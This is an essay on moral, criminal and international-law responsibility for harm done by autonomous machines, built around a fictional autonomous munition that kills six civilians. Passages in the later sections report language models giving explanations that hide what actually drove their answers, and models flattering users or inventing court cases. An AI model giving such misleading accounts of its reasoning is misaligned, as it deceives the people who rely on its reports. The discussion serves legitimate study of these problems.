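# Responsibility for harm done by autonomous machines, and the requirement of human control in international law

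## What has to be decided, and an example to decide it on

An autonomous machine selects its own behaviour without a person approving each step. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars and some weapons. When one of them injures or kills somebody, someone has to decide who is responsible. The usual method is to find the person who did it and ask what that person intended or knew. This works less well here, because whoever switched the machine on did not choose the particular action that caused the harm. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s over whether this leaves a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody meets the conditions of responsibility although it seems that somebody should. Lawyers have asked which crimes and which duties of compensation apply. Governments have discussed the extreme case, weapons that choose their own targets, at the United Nations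 for more than a decade.

### What makes a machine autonomous

"Autonomy" means much less in engineering than in ethics. In moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on her own thoughts and motives and can control her behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that computer scientists usually mean only that a system can carry out complex tasks by itself, for long periods, in surroundings nobody can fully predict. A weapon can be autonomous in this sense without having motives.

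A weapon can find and attack targets by fairly simple means. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous by today's American definition. A programmer could build a crude radar-hunter out of explicit rules, such as "if the antenna picks up a signal of this frequency and pattern, fly towards it." The rule may be bad, but a reviewer can read it before launch and work out what the machine will do with any given signal. After an accident, an investigator can find the faulty line and the person who wrote it.

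Machine learning removes that line. Developers collect many examples, such as photographs labelled "tank" or "not a tank", and run a program that adjusts millions of numerical settings until the system's outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like. The system then labels new images "tank" if they resemble the tank examples in the respects the settings capture, which can be the wrong ones. If most of the tanks in the photographs stood in ploughed fields, a ploughed field may make the system more likely to label an image "tank", and reading the settings will generally not reveal this. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, notes in his commentary on the revised policy, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), that deep neural networks often have problems with transparency and explainability.

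So developers learn how such a system behaves mainly by testing it, which gives them an error rate over the cases they tried but not a list of the situations in which the system will go wrong. Some systems also keep learning after they leave the factory, like Sony's robot dog AIBO, which adapted its walk to the owner's house, so the maker tested a slightly different machine from the one in use.

This affects responsibility because it changes what people could have known. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the law of war, warns in an advocacy paper that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know whom or what they will hit, or when and where. The ICRC (2026) adds that artificial intelligence increases this unpredictability "exponentially", which is better read as emphasis than as measurement.

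### The senses of "responsible"

A van's brakes fail without warning, and the van injures a cyclist. The driver had the van serviced on time and was driving carefully. The driver is responsible in one sense of the word but not in several others.

The answer is yes for causal responsibility, which means only having played a part in the events that led to the harm. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She is causally responsible for their deaths. If she instead drops the tube on purpose because she belongs to a terrorist group, she is also morally responsible, meaning that it would be appropriate to blame her, whether or not anyone does.

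People can escape moral blame through an excuse or an exemption, terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* attributes to the philosopher Gary Watson. The stumbling scientist has an excuse because she is someone we can blame, but not for this. A very young child has an exemption because nobody can reasonably demand better conduct of it. The distinction matters for machines because the doubt about them is whether blame makes sense at all.

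Moral responsibility also includes answerability, which means that others can rightly ask a person for her reasons. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation may have done nothing wrong, but the family can still ask her why she chose to operate. David Shoemaker treats answerability as a separate form of responsibility, concerned with a person's judgments about what was worth doing, while other philosophers use the word for moral responsibility in general. Here it simply means owing an explanation.

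The remaining senses are legal. Criminal responsibility exposes a person to punishment by the state and normally requires mens rea, a mental element such as intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Civil responsibility is a duty to compensate the person harmed. It often depends on negligence, but under strict liability the defendant is liable without proof of fault, so the van's manufacturer might owe the cyclist money even if nobody did anything blameworthy. A state can be responsible under international law when its organs, including its armed forces, breach its obligations. It must then stop the breach and make reparation, but no one can be imprisoned on that ground alone.

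Lauwaert and Oimann also describe role responsibility, a forward-looking sense that covers the duties that come with a job. An engineer has a duty to test a machine before it hurts anyone, and people may later blame her if she neglected that duty. They argue that autonomous technology makes such duties more demanding, since designers must think harder about behaviour they cannot predict.

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. It limits whom and what the parties may attack, and how. Its main principles are distinction between civilian and military targets, proportionality between civilian harm and military advantage, and precaution in attack. The ICRC applies these principles to artificial intelligence as it does to any other means of warfare.

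International criminal law makes individuals punishable for a few very grave crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. National courts and international courts, such as the International Criminal Court, try these crimes.

Neither body of law provides for a machine to be a defendant. International humanitarian law places its obligations on states and individuals, as the Indian news site ThePrint noted in a report on the UN talks.

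### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have known enough about it.

An accident on a bus shows why control matters. A standing passenger falls when the driver brakes hard, and her elbow bruises her neighbour. Nobody sensible blames her, because she could not help it. But she would be partly to blame if she had let go of the rail to type a message, because holding on was up to her. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza define the relevant control more exactly: a person has it when her behaviour comes from a process of her own that responds to reasons. A hypnotised person lacks it, since she would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it. Fischer and Ravizza deny that control also requires the ability to have done otherwise, but this is disputed.

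Control over an act can carry over to its results. Carolina Sartorio states the principle that an agent who is responsible for X is also responsible for Y if X causes Y and the agent meets the knowledge condition with regard to Y. Most arguments about the users of autonomous machines depend on a step like this. A person controls the launch, and the question is whether responsibility for the launch extends to the deaths.

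The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the role of knowledge with an example. John presses a button on a gym wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But suppose he works there, threw away the instructions unread and ignored a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill". Then his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers think that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse.

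Explaining how ignorance becomes culpable is harder. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that throwing away the instructions was itself an act, so the same conditions apply to it. John is to blame for it only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong, or if some still earlier failing explains why he did not know. This argument implies that far fewer people are blameworthy than common sense supposes. Their opponents reply that John is to blame if he could and should have known. The law of negligence broadly follows the opponents' view.

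Two further disputes bear on machines that fail at a known rate. The first is over how specific a person's knowledge must be. A strict view requires John to have believed that Mary might break an arm, while a looser one requires only that he believed someone might get hurt. The second is over whether a person must be thinking of the danger when she acts. Most people would blame a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food, even though the danger was not on her mind. Someone who read a machine's error rate last month and did not think of it today is in much the same position.

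The two conditions may not be fully separate. Alfred Mele and Neil Levy, both cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, treat knowledge as part of control. That view is attractive in the case of autonomous machines, because an operator who cannot tell what the machine will attack has little control over the attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

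The usual vocabulary for human involvement describes a "loop" of decisions that ends in the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out the standard version for weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon applies force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) uses the terms in nearly the same way, with "off the loop" as a synonym for "out of the loop".

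The terms are useful but imprecise, partly because a person has to decide where the loop begins. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and steers itself to it. *Principles into Practice* points out that a human is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance.

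Another difficulty is that the same hardware can fall at different points on the scale. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to an interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator makes the final decision on every attack, which is a human in the loop. Supervision can also be so limited that it hardly counts, so Human Rights Watch groups some on-the-loop weapons with those that have no human in the loop.

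Official definitions do not match these terms. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the US Defense Department's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so on-the-loop weapons are autonomous in American usage. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the policy within 90 days.

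The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, used a similar formula, describing a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). An automatic UN transcript of the session shows that the chair interpreted the definition as covering what a system is capable of, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have identified, such as one particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system picks the objects itself. A weapon that picks its own targets within a class stays within the definition.

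### The farm vehicle

In this fictional case, a commander approves the use of a munition during a war, and an operator launches it. For 30 minutes, it searches a 5 km by 5 km area for armoured vehicles and attacks without further approval. Its recognition software was trained on labelled images, and the maker's tests had shown one misidentification per 100 attacks. The munition hits a farm vehicle and kills six civilians.

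Weapons of this general type exist. Just Security describes the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The fictional munition is also autonomous by the chair's reading, because "armoured vehicles" is a class of targets and the munition picks which vehicle to attack.

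The case is mild in some respects. The search is limited in space and time, which Scharre notes US policy has required since 2023, and the intended targets are of a less risky kind. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these rarely become civilian objects before the strike, whereas a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by noon. But that restriction would not have saved the six people here, because the munition was searching for a permitted kind of target and misidentified another object as one.

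The case is dangerous because it is set on farmland, where there are civilians. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces have so far used such weapons mostly where there are no civilians, though these limits are loosening. The presence of civilians affects how far the maker's test figure can be relied on.

The maker's figure of one misidentification per 100 attacks depends on the mix of vehicles in the tests as well as on how well the munition tells them apart. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it attacks 90% of the armoured vehicles it passes and 1% of the farm vehicles. On a test range with equal numbers of each, farm vehicles account for 0.01 / (0.90 + 0.01) of its attacks, or about 1.1%, which is close to the maker's figure. With the same software, in a district with fifty farm vehicles to every armoured one,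 their share is 0.50 / (0.90 + 0.50), or about 36%. A commander who reads "one in 100" could therefore be badly wrong about the risk even if the maker reported its test results accurately.

Even where the 1% error rate holds, an army that makes 100 such attacks has a 63% chance of at least one misidentification, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The commander of any one attack can say that a mistake was unlikely, but the general staff can hardly say that about the whole campaign.

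The case leaves open whether the commander had read the test results, what the commander and the operator knew about farm traffic in the area, and whether the operator could have called the munition off after launch. Several of the answers depend on these facts. The questions, in order, are:

1. Did the munition act, or did something merely happen?
2. Can anyone rightly blame the munition?
3. If not, is some person morally responsible, whether the commander, the operator or somebody at the maker, or is nobody?
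4. How would ordinary criminal law treat a death that an autonomous machine caused in peacetime?
5. Did the attack break the law of war, and did anyone commit a war crime?
6. If nobody is guilty, who should compensate the families, and should anyone take responsibility regardless?
7. How much human control over such a weapon does international law require?
8. Where a person does approve or supervise the attack, does that person really control it?

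## Deciding whether the machine acted

When the munition turned towards the farm vehicle and dived, either it acted or its movement was merely an event, like a rock falling onto a road. The difference matters because an agent might take on some of the responsibility for the deaths that would otherwise fall on the operator. A rock cannot take on any, so if somebody rolled it down the hill, we hold that person responsible.

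The wording of the official definitions doesn't help decide whether a machine acted. The phrase "identify, select, and engage" makes a weapon sound like something that performs actions, but a sentence can have this grammar without reporting an action. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, compares "I drugged the sentry" with "I contracted malaria". Both sentences have the same form, but only the first reports something the speaker did.

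### The standard theory of action

Donald Davidson argued, mainly in papers of 1963 and 1971, that an action is an event that we can describe in several ways. For example, a man comes home and flips a switch. He thereby turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. He turns on the light intentionally but alerts the prowler unintentionally. According to Davidson, a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under at least one description, so alerting the prowler is also the man's action.

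Under this rule, someone who empties a cup of coffee on purpose has acted. She has also acted if she thought the cup held tea, because she meant to spill whatever was in it. But if the coffee spills because another person bumps her hand, the spill is not her action.

On this theory, an event is intentional under a description when the agent's reasons cause it. A reason consists of a "pro attitude", Davidson's term for wanting, valuing or feeling bound to do things of a certain kind, and a belief that this action, under that description, is of that kind. The man wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it.

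The word "cause" is there because a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. A nephew who visits his rich aunt may be fond of her and also want her money, but only what moved him to visit explains the visit. In 1963 many philosophers denied that reasons could be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with overturning that consensus.

The reasons must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that letting go would rid him of it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Davidson despaired of saying exactly what "the right way" is, and philosophers still have no agreed account.

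In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those about which we can ask "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason in reply. A man sawing a plank may not know that it belongs to Smith. If we ask why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can answer that he didn't know he was, and then the question doesn't apply to his action under that description. Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to look. Davidson disagreed, arguing that someone who presses hard to make ten carbon copies may be making all ten intentionally while knowing only that he is trying.

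Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that intending is more than wanting plus believing. A woman who decides on Monday to take Thursday's train stops weighing whether to go, turns down a lunch on Thursday, and puts off deciding how to reach the station. Her plan is incomplete but stable, and it shapes her further thinking.

The munition has something like the belief and the pro attitude in Davidson's account. Its recognition software gives each object a score, and when the score passes a threshold, the guidance system steers towards the object. If the score is a belief ("that is an armoured vehicle") and the programmed response is a pro attitude (towards hitting armoured vehicles), then the dive was an action, even though the munition misidentified its target. In Davidson's example, an officer aims a torpedo at what he thinks is the *Tirpitz* and sinks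 the *Bismarck*, and sinking the *Bismarck* is still his action. The dispute is therefore over whether the score counts as a belief and the response as a pro attitude.

### Borrowed aims

One family of arguments says that they do not, because everything of that sort in a machine is on loan from people:

1. To act, a system needs states that are about something, and aims of its own.
2. A machine's states are about something only because people take them that way, and its aims are those of its makers and users.
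3. Borrowed meanings and borrowed aims are not enough for action.
4. So the machine does not act.

The best-known defence of premise 2 is John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese and receive sensible answers, though the man understands neither. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Its symbols have meaning for the people who use it, as ink on a page has meaning for readers.

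Deborah Johnson reaches a similar conclusion from action theory in *Computer systems* (2006). She lists five conditions for action: an agent has internal mental states, including an intending to act; there is an outward bodily event; the internal states cause it; it has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. She grants computers the last four, and the munition meets them, since its internal states caused a dive that killed six people. But she denies that computers have mental states. Even if we could construe them as having some mental states, she argues, they would lack intendings to act, because these arise from an agent's freedom and a machine behaves from necessity once people have built and deployed it.

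Johnson distinguishes machines from falling rocks because people design and deploy artefacts for purposes, and those purposes continue to shape what the artefacts do. She therefore wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the artefact and the user together. Her argument is weakest on freedom. If Fischer and Ravizza are right that control requires only a process of one's own that responds to reasons, necessity alone does not rule out control by a machine, and the question becomes what kind of process is running in it.

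Daniel Dennett attacked premise 3 with the example of a person who wants to survive in hibernation until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The builder cannot foresee what the robot will meet, so it must decide for itself how to find energy, avoid dangers and bargain with other robots. Its aims all derive from the builder's, but Dennett argued that this disqualifies the robot only if it also disqualifies us. Natural selection built human beings in much the same way, as vehicles for the survival of their genes, and nobody concludes that our hunger and fear are not really ours.

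This seems right about aims, but it is harder to tell whether it is right about meanings. Perhaps the settings inside the software respond to any large, boxy object in a ploughed field. If so, the software responded to the farm vehicle exactly as those settings determine, and the attack was a mistake only by the standard of what the software was supposed to detect. The people who labelled the photographs set that standard. A frog that snaps at a pellet also makes a mistake, but there the standard comes from what kept frogs alive. A munition has no comparable source for a standard, because it gains nothing from hitting the right target. Premise 2 is therefore quite plausible for this machine, even if it fails for Dennett's robot, which has to keep itself going.

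Dennett also had a more general answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his view, an intentional system is one whose behaviour we can predict and explain by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the beliefs are real. It is better read as justifying talk of beliefs only where such talk captures a pattern we would otherwise miss, which would answer the usual objection that the definition includes thermostats. Such talk captures very little about the munition, because "it flies at whatever scores above the threshold" predicts the dive just as well. But we need it to predict and explain what a program does when it plays chess or negotiates a contract.

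In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed dropping mental states from the test. On their account, a system is an agent if it is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (its experience can change the rules by which it changes state). They apply these criteria at a "level of abstraction", meaning a choice of which features to observe. They compare such agents to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of a morally good action even though we do not hold it responsible, and we can correct a dog that behaves badly.

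The criteria give an odd result here. The munition interacts with its surroundings and moves through its search pattern unprompted, but if its maker froze the software before delivery, it does not adapt. Sony's robot dog would therefore meet the criteria, because it adjusts its walk to the house, but the weapon that killed six people would not. The munition might look adaptive at a coarser level of abstraction, but then the verdict depends on which level we choose. Johnson objects for a different reason. She fears that calling computers moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them. That is a good practical reason for caution, but it would not show that the classification was false.

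### Companies and committees

Companies are the hardest case for the borrowed-aims argument. Most people already accept that companies act, and we speak of signing a contract or dumping waste in a river as something the company did, even though it has no brain of its own and its founders wrote its purposes into its articles.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this way of speaking by defining an agent functionally, as something that has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it towards how things should be, and a capacity to act on both. Their simplest example is a small robot that moves about a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. By that standard the munition is also an agent, though a crude one.

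They think group agency is more than a summary of what the members think. For example, suppose three officers must vote on whether to approve an attack, which is allowed only if the target is military and the expected civilian harm is acceptable.

| | Target is military | Civilian harm is acceptable | Approve the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
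| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition for the attack has majority support, but two of the committee's three members reject the attack itself. If the committee votes on the conditions and draws the conclusion from them, it approves an attack that most of its members oppose. If it votes on the attack directly, its collective view is inconsistent, because it accepts every condition but rejects the attack. A committee that wants to give coherent reasons over time must sometimes hold a position that most of its members do not. List and Pettit take this as evidence that the group has attitudes of its own.

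So an agent can have aims that other people gave it, and can have attitudes without a single mind behind them. This is a problem for Johnson's requirement of mental states. She must either say that companies do not strictly act or explain why they can act without the mental states she requires of computers. The obvious explanation is that a company contains people. Whenever it signs a contract, somebody understands the contract and intends to sign it. The comparison with companies therefore answers premise 3 but helps little with premise 2, because a company's staff understand what its decisions mean, while nothing inside the munition understands anything.

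### Acting for reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make an argument that would survive any improvement in accuracy. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, describes it as one that applies even to machines whose moral decisions are as good as ours. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war ought to act for the right reasons.
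2. Acting for a reason means taking some consideration to count in favour of the act, which requires an attitude such as a belief or a desire.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such attitudes.
4. So autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons, and there is something wrong with letting them decide.

Purves and his co-authors support premise 1 with the example of a sociopathic soldier who follows orders, spares civilians and keeps every rule of war, but does not care at all about other people's suffering. They think the unease many readers feel about sending him to fight should extend to machines. They treat this unease as a serious reason against deployment, but one that other considerations could outweigh, such as saving many innocent lives.

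*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* replies that the comparison makes human soldiers look better than they are, since they sometimes kill out of hatred or for revenge. A weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot have these motives either, so it may be better to send one than a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act well. The paper also raises the possibility that the weapon's behaviour directly expresses its human commanders' reasons. Premise 1 would then apply to the commanders, who can act for good reasons, and the weapon, like a rifle, would not need reasons of its own.

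Simpson, too, argues that the in-principle argument is unsound. The reply about commanders seems the strongest, but it works only if the commanders' reasons cover what happened. The commander had reasons for attacking armoured vehicles in that area, but none for attacking this farm vehicle.

Premise 3 is also open to question. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that a military robot is useful only if it can draw the distinctions that soldiers must draw, such as the one between combatants and noncombatants. A machine that draws them reliably is sensitive to the same facts that are reasons for a soldier. Defenders of the argument will answer that something can be sensitive to a fact without regarding it as a reason, as a smoke alarm is sensitive to smoke without regarding it as a reason to make a noise. They still need to explain what more is required, without simply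 saying "a mind".

### Optimisers and norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, tries to supply such an account. The paper is mainly about large language models whose developers trained them on human feedback, but the argument covers any system whose every step is the result of maximising some quantity:

1. An agent must be able to treat some limits as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere can buy a violation.
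2. An agent must be able to stop when it detects that it is about to cross such a limit, through an interrupt that stands outside its ordinary calculations.
3. Training compresses all values into a single score, so every limit has a price.
4. A system that always picks the highest-scoring option never stops. It only moves to the next best option.
5. So optimising systems are instruments, and making them larger will not change that.

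Radha Sarma illustrates premise 3 with a system in which accuracy contributes 100 points and user satisfaction 10. The system will sacrifice accuracy as soon as doing so yields 101 points of satisfaction. Premise 2 rests on a regress. If the monitor that checks for faults reasons in the same way as the system it checks, it can fail in the same way and needs its own monitor, and so on. Sarma models an interrupt that escapes the regress on pulling a hand off a hot stove, which involves no reasoning.

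The arithmetic does not show that a system with a single score will trade away every limit. Let the score be 100*a* + *s*, where *a* is 1 if the answer is accurate and 0 if it is not, and satisfaction *s* ranges from 0 to 10. Giving up accuracy loses 100 points and gains at most 10, so the system never does it. Sarma would say that this is still only a heavily weighted preference, but the system behaves exactly as one with an absolute limit would, and the difference lies in how we describe its internal workings.

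A bigger problem is the assumption that a trained model is maximising anything when people use it. During training, a program uses the score to adjust the model's settings. Afterwards, the model normally runs without using the score. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the most probable continuation can be a refusal or the marker that ends the answer.

Sarma makes this distinction for human beings. To the objection that evolution optimised us too, Sarma replies that selection produced mechanisms that now run by their own logic and do not pursue fitness at every step. That also fairly describes a trained network. The conclusion may hold for a pure maximiser, but Sarma has not shown that today's systems are pure maximisers.

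Behavioural evidence does not settle whether a machine has the interrupt. Sarma cites models that agree with users' false statements or invent court cases, and takes these failures to show that the models lack it. But people also flatter and bluff, and Sarma says that they have the capacity and fail to use it. No list of failures can show whether a capacity is absent or just unused, and Sarma accepts that outside observation could never conclusively establish that it is present.

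The munition has a kind of interrupt: it stops searching after 30 minutes, whatever is in view. Sarma would class this timer as management from outside, which seems correct. The munition has no rule against attacking a farm vehicle, only a threshold that the vehicle's score exceeded.

### Stated reasons

As of late 2026, the best software agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write a plan, divide it into steps, run tests, and revise the plan when a test fails. When asked, they also explain why they changed a particular file.

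This progress matters a great deal to some of the arguments and not at all to others. Bratman's account of planning is largely about what a system does over time, and an agent that keeps to a plan for hours, fills in the details later and drops options that conflict with it does most of what he describes. Dennett's test also becomes easier to pass as behaviour grows more complicated. The progress does not affect Searle's argument, since a longer rulebook would not teach the man Chinese, and Sarma says that scale is irrelevant. But if machines' successes could not weaken an argument, their failures cannot support it much either. Sarma's examples of invented citations would be just as troubling if the argument were wrong, so they add little to it.

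A software agent can answer Anscombe's question "Why?" in good English, but on Davidson's theory the answer must name what actually caused it to act. Miles Turpin and colleagues, whom Sarma cites, tested whether the explanations given by 2023 language models did so. They showed the models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern that had influenced their answers.

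The models may still have acted, because people also give false accounts of their reasons. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when asked why, but they had still made a choice. A false account of one's reasons is a failure of self-knowledge, which does not rule out action on Davidson's theory, because the theory requires only that *some* reason of the agent's caused the behaviour.

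Engineers can test a machine's stated reason for acting by rerunning its decision under changed conditions, which they cannot do with a person. Suppose a software agent's explanation for deleting a file is that no other program used it. An engineer can restore the starting position, add a program that does use the file, and run the agent again. If it still deletes the file, the stated reason was not why it did so. If it repeatedly leaves the file alone, the consideration did make a difference. However, the test cannot establish that the agent took the consideration *as* a reason, since a smoke alarm also responds reliably to smoke without taking it as a reason to sound.

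The munition's log does not give reasons for the attack. If it records "armoured vehicle" with a high score, an investigator could run the classifier on the same image with the ploughed field replaced by tarmac. If the score drops sharply, then even the simple causal explanation, that the munition attacked because the object looked like an armoured vehicle, was wrong.

On balance, a machine like this one did not act in Davidson's sense. Its "belief" can be correct or incorrect only by its makers' standard, its "desire" is a fixed response, and attributing beliefs and desires to it lets us predict nothing that we couldn't predict from its threshold alone. It counts as an agent under List and Pettit's definition, but so does a robot that sets cylinders upright, and nobody would think that such an agent relieves its owner of responsibility. The software agents come much closer to acting, and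 philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether they do.

### If the machine did not act

Two possibilities remain. The deaths were part of what some person did, or they were an accident.

Davidson argues that a person's action can be described by its consequences. In his example, a queen moves her hand so that poison runs into the king's ear, and the king dies. Moving her hand and killing him are the same action, described first by the movement and then by its result. She does not act again when the poison takes effect. Davidson calls this stretching of descriptions the "accordion effect", a name he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. It applies only to agents. If a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter broke the window, but not that the bat did.

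The operator is in the same position as the queen. Pressing the launch button was intentional under the description "attacking armoured vehicles in this area", and it caused the deaths of six civilians. The operator therefore killed them, though not intentionally under the description "killing six civilians", just as the officer sank the *Bismarck*. The munition searched for some minutes first, but that delay makes no difference, because someone who uses a slow poison still kills the victim.

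Some philosophers find it strange that the killing would be over before anyone has died. An older entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related puzzle about someone who deliberately causes himself to trip. That description is true only if both the tripping and the movement that causes it occur, but presumably only the movement is intentional. Davidson answers that a description can mention a consequence without making it part of the action. The link from the operator to the deaths is the same however this is settled.

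The commander is further removed from the death than the operator, who acts in between. Davidson discusses Jones, who intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford. Jones did not shoot Clifford, but he caused the death, whether or not we say that he killed him. The same holds for the commander who approved the launch. If the munition were itself an agent, the operator would also be in Jones's position.

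Whether the machine itself acted can matter a great deal. *Robots and respect* considers whether autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, and concedes that the strongest form of its argument requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the robot is only the means by which commanders kill, the objection has to rest on conventions about what respect demands. But even if a munition did act, its operator would still have acted too, just as a person can have played a part in a killing when someone else pulled the trigger.

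The deaths are an accident in the relevant sense only if they did not begin with an intentional action of the right kind. Davidson's officer is not the agent if a wave throws him against the firing button. Likewise, nobody attacks anything if the operator's truck hits a pothole and someone's elbow strikes the launch key. The same is true if a short circuit launches the munition from its crate, although someone may have been careless in storing it.

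An attack that hits a farm vehicle through misidentification is still an act, even though the operator did not mean to hit one and people often call such cases accidents too. The accordion effect lets us attribute the deaths to the operator, but this does not establish that the operator is to blame. We could also attribute them to the engineer who trained the software and the clerk who ordered the batteries, because each intentionally did something that helped to cause the deaths.

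## Deciding whether the machine can be blamed

Even if the munition did act when it dived at the farm vehicle, that would not be enough to make it a fit target for blame. A dog that steals a chicken from the kitchen table acts, and even gets what it wanted, but it is exempt from blame, as a very young child is. Philosophers disagree about what the dog lacks, and therefore about what a machine would need to be blameworthy.

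### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza explain their requirement that behaviour come from the agent's own reasons-responsive process. The agent must be receptive to reasons, meaning that it recognises them, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. A man who would skip a football match if the ticket cost £1,000, but not if it cost £2,000, does not grasp price as a reason. The agent must also be reactive, meaning that in at least one situation with a sufficient reason to do otherwise, it would act on that reason. Fischer and Ravizza keep this second demand weak so that people who know better and do wrong anyway can still be blamed.

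We can apply this to the munition by changing the scene. If there were children on the trailer, or if headquarters radioed that the last enemy armour had left an hour ago, that would be a sufficient reason not to attack. But neither would change what the munition does unless it happened to push the recognition score below the threshold. A better weapon might have a second classifier that detects civilians and blocks the attack, but it would still respond to only one moral consideration.

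Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, divides responsiveness to moral reasons more finely, into three abilities. For example, Aleks can walk home by a short path and injure a bystander, or by a longer path and injure nobody. To respond to the moral reason, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short path, and change his route because of it. A person can have one of these abilities and lack another, since someone may know that pain counts against an act but be bad at reading faces. The weapon with the civilian detector does something like noticing and changing course, but it never weighs the civilian's presence against anything.

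Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, thinks that no algorithm can do the weighing. A robot may offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but she argues that the person's struggle is an instruction for the robot rather than a reason. She says we can program an algorithm but not persuade it. This part of her case is dated. Users now argue with language models every day, and the models often change their answers or decline a task on ethical grounds. But they sometimes give way to bad arguments too, as in the flattery that Sarma complains of. A fair test would present a model with good and bad objections to the same plan and see which ones change its behaviour. If both do, the model is responding to pressure. If it reliably changes its behaviour only for the good ones, it meets much of the demand for receptivity, at least in the cases tested.

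The process must also be the agent's own. According to Fischer and Ravizza, people make it their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. A child comes to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others can fairly praise or resent for them. The munition has no view of itself. A software agent can write that deleting a file was its own mistake, but that alone is weak evidence that it sees itself as responsible, because developers could train a model to write this about any deletion, including one that somebody else carried out.

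### Engineered histories

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that a robot could have every capacity that moral agency requires and still not be responsible, because of how it acquired them. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that a person's autonomy depends on her history as well as her present state of mind.

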